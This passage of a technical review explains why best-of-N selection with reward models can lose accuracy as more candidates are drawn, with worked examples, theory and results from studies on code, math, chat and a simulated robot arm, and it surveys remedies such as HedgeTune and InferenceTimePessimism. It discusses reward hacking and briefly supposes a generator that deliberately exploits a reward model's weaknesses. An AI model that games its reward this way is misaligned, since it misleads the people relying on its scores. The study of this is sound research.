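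On MBPP+, the first doubling used about 80 extra tokens per problem for each percentage point gained, and the last, from 8 to 16 candidates, used about 2,200. The last doubling solved roughly four more of the 378 problems, or about one percentage point. That gain is hard to distinguish from noise, since the standard deviation over three runs at N = 2 was 0.92 points. The drop on HumanEval+ after N = 2, about four problems out of 164, is also hard to distinguish from noise.

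The fall on BigCodeBench at N = 2 is too large to dismiss this way. Zeng and colleagues' results for the same generator may explain it. The generator solved 41.8% of BigCodeBench tasks with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, but only 37.3% of its randomly sampled programs were correct. The 41.64% at N = 1 is close to the greedy figure and barely varied between runs, so it may have come from greedy decoding. If so, moving to N = 2 replaced one greedy program with two sampled ones that were each less likely to be correct, and the selector needed four candidates to make up the loss.

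The MBPP+ gains are also smaller when measured against greedy decoding. The accuracy at N = 1 is close to Zeng and colleagues' average for sampled programs (65.6%), while greedy decoding reached 71.4%. Against that baseline, which takes no more compute than one sample, best-of-2 gains nothing and best-of-16 gains about three points. Zeng and colleagues tested the same generator and reward model on MBPP+ up to N = 64 and measured 74.9% at N = 16, 75.4% at 32 and 75.1% at 64. Coverage at N = 64 was 90.7%, which leaves a selection gap of almost 16 points.

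### Choosing a reward model

The case for a domain-specific reward model is strong for code, although general-purpose models also have some value. Zeng and colleagues used three general-purpose reward models to select from 16 programs per problem, generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Average accuracy across their benchmarks was between 37.3% and 42.5% with these models, compared with 40.9% for greedy decoding and 47.7% with their own 7-billion-parameter code reward model, AceCodeRM-7B. The sampled programs were correct only 30.6% of the time on average, so even the weakest general-purpose model did better than random selection, though worse than greedy decoding.

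General models have improved since. In Zhu and colleagues' later comparison over four benchmarks, with N = 8 and a different generator, a newer general model reached 41.2%, AceCodeRM-7B 40.5% and CodeScaler 44.2% (CodeScaler's earlier figure of 42.9% comes from the separate comparison on labels). CodeScaler was initialized from that general model, so the three-point difference between them is a fairly clean estimate of the gain from further training on code.

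A larger reward model usually selects better, but the gain varies. CodeScaler's best-of-8 accuracy was 38.2% with 1.7 billion parameters, 39.8% with 4 billion and 44.2% with 8 billion. By enlarging their reward model from 7 to 32 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues gained 3.1 points at N = 64 on programs from Mistral-7B, the weakest of their three generators, 1.4 on those from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.5 on those from Llama. For Llama's programs, the starting model mattered more than size. At about the same size, a reward model that Zeng and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-Coder beat one built on Llama by 6.1 points, which they attribute to Qwen's much greater exposure to code.

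That result also bears on whether to train a reward model on the generator's own outputs. The argument for doing so is that each generator makes characteristic mistakes, which the reward model needs to have seen in training. Zeng and colleagues' rule was to draw training programs from the model they were turning into a reward model. If they followed it for both versions, the Llama-based reward model was trained on Llama's own programs and still judged them less well than the Qwen-based one. CodeScaler, trained on programs from a Qwen model, also works for other generators. On 239 contest problems, it raised accuracy from 18.4% to 25.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and from 15.9% to 21.8% for Llama. Matching the training programs to the generator may still help, but knowledge of the domain seems to matter more.

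Filtering malformed answers before scoring is the easiest choice to justify. A program with a syntax error can't be correct, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't guarantee it a low score. Zeng and colleagues' rule increases this risk because it keeps programs that fail every test out of the training pairs, so the reward model isn't trained on code that won't run. Zhu and colleagues extract the code from each response, check that it parses and give anything that fails a score below every valid program. Their evidence that this helps comes from reinforcement learning, where a general reward model with the filter and adjusted scores trained a better generator than the same model without them. For best-of-N, the parsing check takes almost no compute, but their other rule, which rejects any response with more than one block of code, could discard a correct program that the generator wrote in two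 parts.

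## Why reward-model selection can get worse with more samples

The imaginary reward model X did best at about N = 4 and then got worse, because it overrated 8.4% of all candidates. A much rarer flaw has the same effect. Suppose that, on the same problem, 30% of candidates are correct, 69% are wrong and score below every correct one, and 1% are wrong but always score highest. A correct candidate then outscores a wrong one 98.6% of the time, compared with 88% for model X.

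Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the pool contains at least one correct candidate and no overrated one. The pool is free of overrated answers with probability 0.99^N. From this, subtract the probability that every candidate is plainly wrong, 0.69^N:

accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| N | Chance of no overrated answer | Best-of-N accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 96% | 73% | 76% |
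| 10 | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| 16 | 85% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 53% | 53% | almost 100% |
| 256 | 8% | 8% | almost 100% |

Adding a candidate helps if all the earlier ones are plainly wrong and the new one is correct, and it does harm if a correct answer was winning and the new one is overrated. The fifth candidate has a 6.8% chance of helping and a 0.7% chance of doing harm. For the eleventh, the chances are 0.7% and 0.9%, so accuracy peaks at N = 10. Beyond that, nearly every pool already contains a correct answer, so another candidate rarely helps but still has a 1% chance of being overrated.

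This is *overoptimization*: selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

Making overrated candidates rarer delays the drop in accuracy more than it shifts the peak. If 0.1% of candidates are overrated, accuracy peaks at 98% near N = 16 and falls to 50% at about N = 690, compared with about N = 69 in the original case.

Accuracy is much lower on hard problems. If 1% of candidates are correct and 1% are overrated, accuracy peaks at about 25% near N = 69, where coverage is 50%. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) has a related result about hard prompts. If the number of good candidates is fixed, increasing N can only raise the chance of selecting a bad answer that the reward model rates as acceptable.

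### The top of the ranking

The same calculation works for any reward model. Imagine sorting all the answers a generator might give to one problem by their scores, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Q(u) be the probability that an answer at position u is correct. The highest of N independent candidates lands at position u with density N·u^(N−1), so

accuracy = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

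In the worked case, Q is 0 up to position 0.69, then 1 up to 0.99, then 0 again, and the integral gives the formula above.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this identity to work out when best-of-N accuracy can fall. As N grows, the density moves towards the top, and at N = 64 the top 1% of positions has 47% of the weight. They prove that the accuracy curve never has more turning points than Q, and that accuracy can fall only if Q falls somewhere, though selection can smooth out a dip in Q.

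A flaw limited to a reward model's top-ranked answers has little effect when N is small. If two reward models rank answers identically except in the top fraction δ of positions, their accuracies at N differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is never more than Nδ. A flaw that affects only the top one in 10,000 answers lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point at N = 100, so an evaluator who stops there will probably miss it. The flaw becomes serious when N approaches 1/δ.

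### Why the tail of the error matters

Many reward-model errors do not make selection worse as the number of samples grows. Suppose that answer quality is normally distributed, and that a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent normal error with the same variance. The expected maximum of N standard normal draws is 1.5 for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000. It grows roughly as √(2 log N), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to bound what any selector can achieve.

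In this setting, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

When quality and scoring error have equal variances, on average half of the winner's lead in score comes from higher quality and half from error. In units of the standard deviation of quality, the winner's expected score is 2.2, 3.5 and 4.6 above average at the three values of N, and its expected quality is 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3 above average. As N grows, the score overstates quality by more, but expected quality still rises.

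Whether selection gets worse with more samples depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become less likely as they get larger, which is a property of the *tail* of the error distribution. A high score can mean that the answer is good, or that it is bad and the error was large. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, with a true quality of 1, and the rest are wrong, with a true quality of 0. A score of 10 then requires an error of 9 on a correct answer or 10 on a wrong one. The table compares how likely these are under three error distributions.

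| Error distribution | Correct : wrong likelihood ratio at a score of 3 | Ratio at a score of 10 | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 0.5 | 148 | about 180 million | approaches 100% |
| Laplace, variance 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 | levels off at 76% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.9 | 1.5 | rises, then returns towards 30% |

Under Gaussian error, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that the answer is almost certainly correct. The Laplace distribution's tail shrinks by the same factor with every unit, so beyond a certain point a higher score adds no further evidence. Its 76% is the limit that Dorner and colleagues' formula gives for a ratio of 7.4. Under the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, errors of 9 and 10 are about equally common, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of correctness, and best-of-N falls back toward random selection. Gui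 and colleagues prove these three outcomes for any bounded measure of quality.

If a reward model's errors have the same distribution for correct and wrong answers, a correct answer is at least as likely as a wrong one to get the highest score. Selection is then at least as accurate as picking a sample at random, however heavy the tail of the error distribution. Accuracy falls to zero in the worked example because only wrong answers have large errors.

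Gaussian errors can do the same if their spread differs between right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. At small N, the higher mean tends to win. At large N, the larger spread wins, because the top score in each group grows roughly as its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 log N). If μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, accuracy rises and then falls, and the two top scores are level near

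N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.5, this is about 3,000 when the means are 2 points apart and about 7 when they are 1 point apart. The formula only approximates the peak for large N, but it indicates how sensitive the turning point is to small differences between reward models or between problems.

The same analysis gives four basic shapes for the accuracy curve. Accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, and falls otherwise. The tails separately determine whether accuracy ends near 100% or near zero with many samples, so it can rise at first and later fall, or fall at first and later recover.

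Yano and colleagues used six well-rated reward models to score the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had released for mathematics and programming contests. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of the problem instances they tabulated, but wrong answers often had the larger spread of scores. When both are true, accuracy eventually declines as samples are added. In their plots, best-of-N accuracy improved slowly, levelled off or fell, depending on the reward model and dataset, while coverage kept rising.

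### Two measured declines

Cobbe and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K and found that performance declined beyond 400 solutions per problem. They suggest that a longer search eventually turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Two of their other results fit this explanation. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse rules of thumb. Taking a vote among several top-scoring solutions also beat returning the highest-scoring one. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

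Measuring such a curve for chat is harder because people have to judge the answers. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then selected answers with a proxy and graded them with the gold model.

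The gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, they measured how far selection moves the returned answers away from the generator's usual ones. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For best-of-N it follows from the density N·u^(N−1) above:

KL = ∫ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With d = √KL, the gold score relative to its starting value followed

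R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The term αd is the early gain and βd² is the growing loss. The team chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then ran an experiment up to N = 60,000, which it predicted well. This makes it stronger evidence than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

The slope of R is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/(2β),

with a height of α²/(4β). Since log N is close to d² + 1 for large N, a peak at d = 2 means N of about 150, and a peak at d = 3 means about 22,000. A moderately better reward model can therefore delay the peak enormously. The decline is also gradual when plotted against N. If the peak is at d = 2, best-of-60,000 still keeps about two thirds of the maximum gain.

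β fell smoothly as the number of parameters in the proxy increased. For a given α, a smaller β makes the peak later and higher. Proxies of every size ranked answers little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though α and β changed less regularly with data than with model size. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, but four times as many comparisons helped considerably.

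Increasing the generator's size made less difference. The generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but both peaked at almost the same d.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, but on a single prompt the gold score can fall and then recover. One riddle in the paper asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy score never fell as N grew, but the gold score did. The selected answer was "A sponge" at N = 10 (gold score 0.48), an answer about stirring liquid at N = 30 (−0.15), an answer about a tornado from N = 100 to N = 1,000 (−0.34), and a pothole at N = 30,000 (0.55).

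The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect judge too. The experiment measures the gap between two models, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao, writing as leogao, lists three ways a reward model trained on human feedback can go wrong. It may fail on answers unlike its training data, it may not fit that data properly, and the data may not reflect what people intended. Overoptimization measured against real human preferences could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

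### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their results using four types of the effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- *Regressional*: the score is quality plus noise, so the winner is partly good and partly lucky.
- *Extremal*: the relation between score and quality breaks down among unusual answers. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may also give high scores to absurdly long ones.
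- *Causal*: a feature goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be long, but picking a longer answer need not give a more informative one.
- *Adversarial*: the generator deliberately writes answers that exploit the reward model.

If quality and noise are normally distributed, the regressional type alone produces the harmless case above, in which the score overestimates quality but quality keeps rising. Since the gold score fell, something else must have contributed. The team attributes the falling term βd² mainly to the extremal type, and part of the shortfall in αd to the regressional type.

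This interpretation of the two terms is plausible, but no experiment isolated either cause. Heavy-tailed noise could also cause a fall. When a commenter doubted that the types separate neatly, leogao agreed that only part of the regressional type separates neatly and said the rest is "a bit blurry".

The adversarial type is probably absent from Gao and colleagues' experiments, because they considered their models too weak for such strategies. Cobbe and colleagues also use the word "adversarial", but for wrong answers that happen to fool the verifier. Best-of-N can select such answers even when the generator isn't trying to produce them, since a large enough random sample will contain some. A generator that did aim at the reward model's weaknesses would produce them more often, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas might then fail.

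### A bound with a best N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive the rise and fall from one assumption about the reward model's accuracy. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who trained models to score their own answers.) With true quality and reward scores on the same bounded scale, let ε² be the average squared difference between the two over the generator's ordinary answers. Let C measure how rare good answers are. If the goal is a correct answer and a share p of candidates is correct, C is 1/p.

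The *regret* is how far the expected quality of the returned answer falls short of the goal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that once N is somewhat larger than C, the regret is at most

C/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term reflects the risk that the pool contains no good answer, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the loss caused by the reward model's errors. Best-of-N is at most N times as likely to return any particular answer as a single sample is. The average squared error on the returned answer is therefore at most N·ε², and the typical error is at most √N·ε. So a reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers may be badly wrong on the ones it selects.

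Take C = 10, meaning that one candidate in ten is correct, and ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| N | C/N | √(N·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two terms are equal at N = (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 100 here. Their sum is smallest at about N = 159, but the difference is negligible given the missing constants. A sum near 1 gives no useful guarantee, since regret can't exceed 1 on this scale.

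In the 1% case at the start of this section, if the overrated answers score about 1 instead of 0 and all other scores are accurate, then ε² is 0.01, ε is 0.1 and C is 3.3. The formula gives an N of about 10, which matches the true peak, although such close agreement is partly luck.

Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that best-of-N can get worse as N grows. The upper bound alone doesn't show this, since the true regret might be much smaller. For any small ε and any reasonably large N, there is a problem and a reward model with error at most ε for which the regret is at least about √(N·ε²). They also show that for any choice of N there is a case in which best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3), which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.01. As a remedy, they propose a different selection rule, which achieves a regret of order ε when good answers are not too rare.

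These are worst cases, and the guarantee is better when answers are simply right or wrong. The first term then shrinks much faster, as exp(−N/C), and a good choice of N is about C·log(1/ε). For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 46. With N chosen this way, best-of-N is close to the best any selection rule can guarantee. The second term remains, so the guarantee still eventually weakens as N grows.

The bound is also hard to apply to a particular reward model. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score would change ε without changing which answer is selected. Like pairwise accuracy, ε averages over all answers, so two reward models with the same ε can behave differently at large N.

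### Where declines appear

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K with four openly available reward models, using 20,000 stored answers per question. With the weakest reward model, OASST, accuracy rose and then fell for several generators as N grew, while the average reward score kept rising.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the reward model. The table shows how much accuracy changed when each reward model selected among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, compared with taking a single answer.

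| Reward model | Parameters | Change in accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% |

Selecting from 8,192 samples with the OASST reward model gave worse results than not selecting at all. The other three models still helped, but results at 8,192 samples alone don't show whether they had done better with fewer samples. The result can't be attributed to model size alone, because the four models differ in their training data and methods. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

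Accuracy can start to fall at much smaller sample counts. Gui and colleagues analysed a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models on five tasks: two knowledge tests, mathematics problems, an instruction-following task and MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on MBPP+, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average.

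Among these six, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B reached its highest accuracy at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others already lowered accuracy at N = 2. By N = 32, InternLM2-7B had lowered it by 17.1 points and Nemotron-340B by 7.6. A very large reward model can thus do worse than random selection on code. The team did not establish why code was affected, and the risk varied with the generator as well as the reward model. These results strengthen the case for using a reward model trained on code. On the other tasks, 32 answers are too few to show rarer flaws.

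Accuracy can also decline because the reward model receives the answers in an unsuitable format. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues stored 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and scored them with a reward model from the Tulu 3 family. When the input contained both question and answer, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and did not clearly fall afterwards. When it contained only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder in the usual chat layout removed the clear decline, so much of the decline may have come from the changed layout rather than the missing question.

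### Causes of a plateau or a fluctuation

Accuracy falls with more samples only if answers near the top of the ranking become less likely to be correct as their scores rise. It can level off if those answers just stop becoming more likely to be correct, as happens under Laplace error, where every very high score is equally informative. Ties for the top score and problems that the generator never solves also cause accuracy to level off.

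Some apparent plateaus are slow improvements. With Gaussian error, increasing the number of samples, N, from 100 to 10,000 raises the expected highest draw only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations. Gui and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the error rate falls more slowly than any power of 1/N when answers are simply right or wrong. With a perfect selector, the chance of failure on a given problem shrinks exponentially with N.

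Average accuracy across problems can also level off at a value that no single problem has. Suppose the 1% flaw affects half of a benchmark's problems, and the reward model is perfect on the other half. Average accuracy peaks above 90%, then falls and levels off at 50%, because selection succeeds almost every time on one half and almost never on the other. An evaluator who looked only at large N would see a flat line and might miss that extra samples had already sharply reduced accuracy on half the problems at smaller N.

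Most fluctuation in published curves is probably noise, but a mixture of easy and hard problems can make accuracy fall and then recover. Suppose half the problems follow the worked case, and on the other half only 0.1% of candidates are correct but they always score highest. Average accuracy is 44% at N = 10, falls to 15% at N = 256 as the first half fails, and rises to 49% at N = 4,000 as the generator solves the second half. Plotting easy and hard problems separately would reveal the cause.

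### When to expect no decline

Drawing more samples never lowers accuracy if higher-scoring answers are always at least as likely to be correct. This condition holds when the reward model's error is independent of the answer's content and has a Gaussian or Laplace tail. Real reward models' errors depend on content, so the condition may not hold. For example, the length preference suspected in CodeScaler would favour long wrong programs over short correct ones.

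A more practical condition is that N stays far below 1/δ, where δ is the share of candidates that are wrong but overrated. If δ is 1 in 10,000, best-of-16 has at most a 0.16% chance of drawing such a candidate. Many applications use a small enough N that this condition could realistically hold, if the reward model suits the task.

A rise in accuracy so far is only weak evidence that accuracy will keep rising with more samples. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the error had a moderately heavy tail (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom), and accuracy rose all the way to N = 512. Their theory implies that it must eventually fall back to the level of random selection.

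## Detecting and limiting the decline

The simplest safeguard is to check for the decline before relying on a large N. A developer can sample one large pool of candidates for each of a hundred or more problems with trusted labels, then plot the accuracy and average reward score of the selected answers against N. The score curve can't fall, because an extra candidate never lowers the highest score in the pool, so its rise isn't evidence of better answers. The important point is the N at which accuracy stops rising with the score. For mathematics, one reference answer per problem is enough to label every candidate, and for code, a hidden test suite can label them.

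*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on a simulated robot arm. A model proposes N short sequences of movements, with N up to 75, a simulator predicts the outcome of each, and the arm executes the one with the best score. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, then rescored each selected sequence without them. On a task of placing a frying pan, the flawed score rose from 0.119 at N = 5 to 0.196 at N = 75, while the accurate score of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The size of the gap is meaningful here because both scores use the same scale. With a reward model, whose score has no fixed scale, only the directions of the two curves can be compared.

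*Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026) uses a model's labelled answers to forecast the gain from extra inference compute before any reward model scores them.

A single N chosen this way suits the average prompt but may be wrong for most individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts match the earlier case, where 30% of candidates are correct and 1% are overrated. On the other half, only 2% of candidates are correct, but they always score highest.

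| N | Prompts with overrated answers | Prompts with rare correct answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 18% | 53% |
| 69 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 256 | 8% | 99% | 54% |

Choosing N from the plot would give N = 69, which is far too many samples for half the prompts and too few for the rest. With the right N for each kind of prompt, the average would be about 94%. Huang and colleagues, who proved the earlier bound on best-of-N regret, warn that it may be impossible to know the safe N for each prompt.

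The robot data show a similar pattern. Across all 60 task cases and three kinds of simulator error, the share of episodes completed safely rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75. In one group of five tasks, it fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. That is only six episodes out of 50, and the team picked this group because it showed the effect, so the true decline is probably smaller.

### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

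Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace reading the peak off a plot with solving an equation. As before, let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at position u in the score ranking. Expected quality under best-of-N stops rising where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, taken from 0 to 1.

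Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates Q from a set of answers that each have a reward score and a true score, then finds the root numerically. In the 1% case, Q is 1 between positions 0.69 and 0.99 and 0 elsewhere. The equation reduces to 0.99^N · ln 0.99 = 0.69^N · ln 0.69, whose root is N = 10, matching the table of accuracies.

This relies on a theorem called the inevitability of reward hacking. The theorem requires that raising the parameter make high-scoring answers relatively more likely (formally, the family of distributions is strictly totally positive of order 2) and that the derivative of the log-density with respect to the parameter increase with the score. Best-of-N meets both conditions. Under them, expected quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. "Inevitability" is a strong word for this, since the theorem also allows steady improvement,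 or an early fall followed by recovery.

The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. The mixed benchmark described earlier is a counterexample, because it meets the conditions but its accuracy turns twice, rising, falling and then recovering. The conclusion does hold if Q itself turns at most once, which agrees with Gui and colleagues' result on turning points. In practice, a root could be a trough or the lower of two peaks, so the whole curve is still worth plotting.

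HedgeTune also tunes two other selection rules:

- *Soft best-of-N* picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is uniform, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. The best λ is the one at which, among the answers the rule returns, score and quality no longer correlate.
- *Best-of-Poisson* draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, samples one more candidate than that, and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, this comes very close to the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence from the generator, and it has only one parameter.

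Best-of-Poisson prevents a decline only if someone tunes μ. In the 1% case, its accuracy is 0.99e^(−0.01μ) − 0.69e^(−0.31μ), which peaks at 86% near μ = 10 and then falls towards zero. Ordinary best-of-N peaks slightly higher, at 88%.

For a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained small reward models on the larger model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and used them to select among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, tuning any of the three rules found a good selection strength. Where stronger selection lowered true quality from the start, the best λ was 0, which means no selection.

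In a solvable regression model from *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), there is also an optimal finite number of samples when the reward is poorly aligned, and an optimal softness of selection for any fixed number of samples. On the robot tasks at N = 75, Khattar and colleagues found that soft selection raised safe completion by about four percentage points under two kinds of simulator error and about one point under the third. These gains are from the best of four settings, with 600 episodes each, so they may be partly luck. They call the method a modest mitigation, and no single setting was best for every error type.

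Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune to several judges. Their rule is a weighted sum of reward-model scores and the log-probabilities that language models assign to an answer, with the weights fitted on a small labelled set. A weight can be negative if a judge is reliably wrong. Extra judges help less when they make the same mistakes. In the paper's model of yes-or-no questions with normally distributed evidence, four independent judges that are each right 84% of the time reach 98% accuracy together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the judges, four reach 90%, and no number of them exceeds 92%.

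The robot study, which Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino also worked on, tested fitted weights on 57 held-out cases. Safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% under one kind of simulator error, but both completion and safety got worse under another.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that lets N grow without selecting ever harder on the score. It aims to return each answer y with probability

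π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}.

Here π_ref(y) is the generator's probability of writing y, r(y) is the reward score, β is a setting, and λ (not the λ in soft best-of-N) is chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ are never returned, and above λ the weight grows linearly with the score. This distribution maximises the average score minus β times the *χ² divergence*, a penalty based on the squared change in each answer's probability relative to the generator.

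The algorithm approximates it with samples:

1. Sample N candidates and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average of max{0, (r − λ)/β} over the candidates is 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Go through a set of N candidates and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M, where M = (highest possible score − λ)/β. Return the first one accepted.
4. If all N fail, return one further sample.

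The published algorithm draws new candidates for step 3, but the experiments reused the first set and fell back on best-of-N when no candidate passed.

The 1% case shows the role of β if the plainly wrong answers score 0, the correct ones 0.9 and the overrated ones 1. When N is large, the rule behaves as follows.

| β | λ | Accuracy | Average number of candidates tried in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
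| 1 | −0.72 | 49% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 96% | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 87% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0% | 100 |

With β = 0.1, accuracy stays at 96% for any N, while best-of-N drops to 8% by N = 256. With β = 0.001, the rule returns only overrated answers and is no better than best-of-N with a very large N.

The guarantee does not worsen with N because of the cap M. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as the generator would, which put √(N·ε²) into its regret bound. Here the factor is at most about M, whatever N is. On a scale from 0 to 1, once N exceeds roughly 1/β, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

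√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

with C and ε as before. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01 they sum to 0.09, compared with 0.19 for best-of-N at its best N. That β is about 0.003, so the rule needs at least several hundred candidates. The guarantee is also only a floor: accuracy that starts above it can still drift down as N grows.

The measured gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. On GSM8K with the weak OASST reward model, best-of-N at 8,192 samples lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, a gain about as large as its margin of error. With the strongest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism gained 12.4% and best-of-N gained 13.1%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the comparison used the best β for InferenceTimePessimism and a fixed N for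 best-of-N.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) observe that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in the InferenceTimePessimism experiments. They prove that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons. They also propose a simpler method for raising N without worrying about a decline. It draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score (rounded up), and returns one of those at random.

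In the 1% case, this rule settles at 90% with M = 10, because 90% of the top 10% are correct, and at zero with M = 100. Sriraman and Block still expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when no guarantee for large N is needed.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat all high scores alike. *Caution*, the method in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lowers the scores of unusual answers, on which a reward model is least reliable. On the way to a score, the reward model converts an answer into internal features. A smaller network learns to predict those features from ordinary answers by the same generator. Its predictions are good for answers like the ones it trained on and poor for others, so the prediction error measures unfamiliarity. Selection then uses

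adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error.

Training requires prompts and the generator's own answers, but no labels. At answer time, the extra passes use about as much compute as the original scoring and can run in parallel with it.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with OASST, with N up to 512. The prediction network was trained only on GSM8K, so the other two benchmarks test it on unfamiliar problems. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at N = 512.

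| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward score minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K and also raises the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, it works best without the reward score. This is good evidence that unfamiliar answers caused much of the decline, but it also shows a drawback of the method, since the right λ depends on how bad the reward model is on the given problems. On GSM8K, the results were good over a fairly wide range of settings.

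Some of the penalty's benefit may come from demoting answers that lack the required format. In one of the paper's examples, a long wrong answer without the required final line ranked first of 1,000 by reward score but 996th after the penalty. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features helped much less (74.9% at best for N = 512, against 81.0%). Larger prediction networks reproduced the features more accurately but led to slightly worse selection, apparently because they could also predict the features of strange answers.

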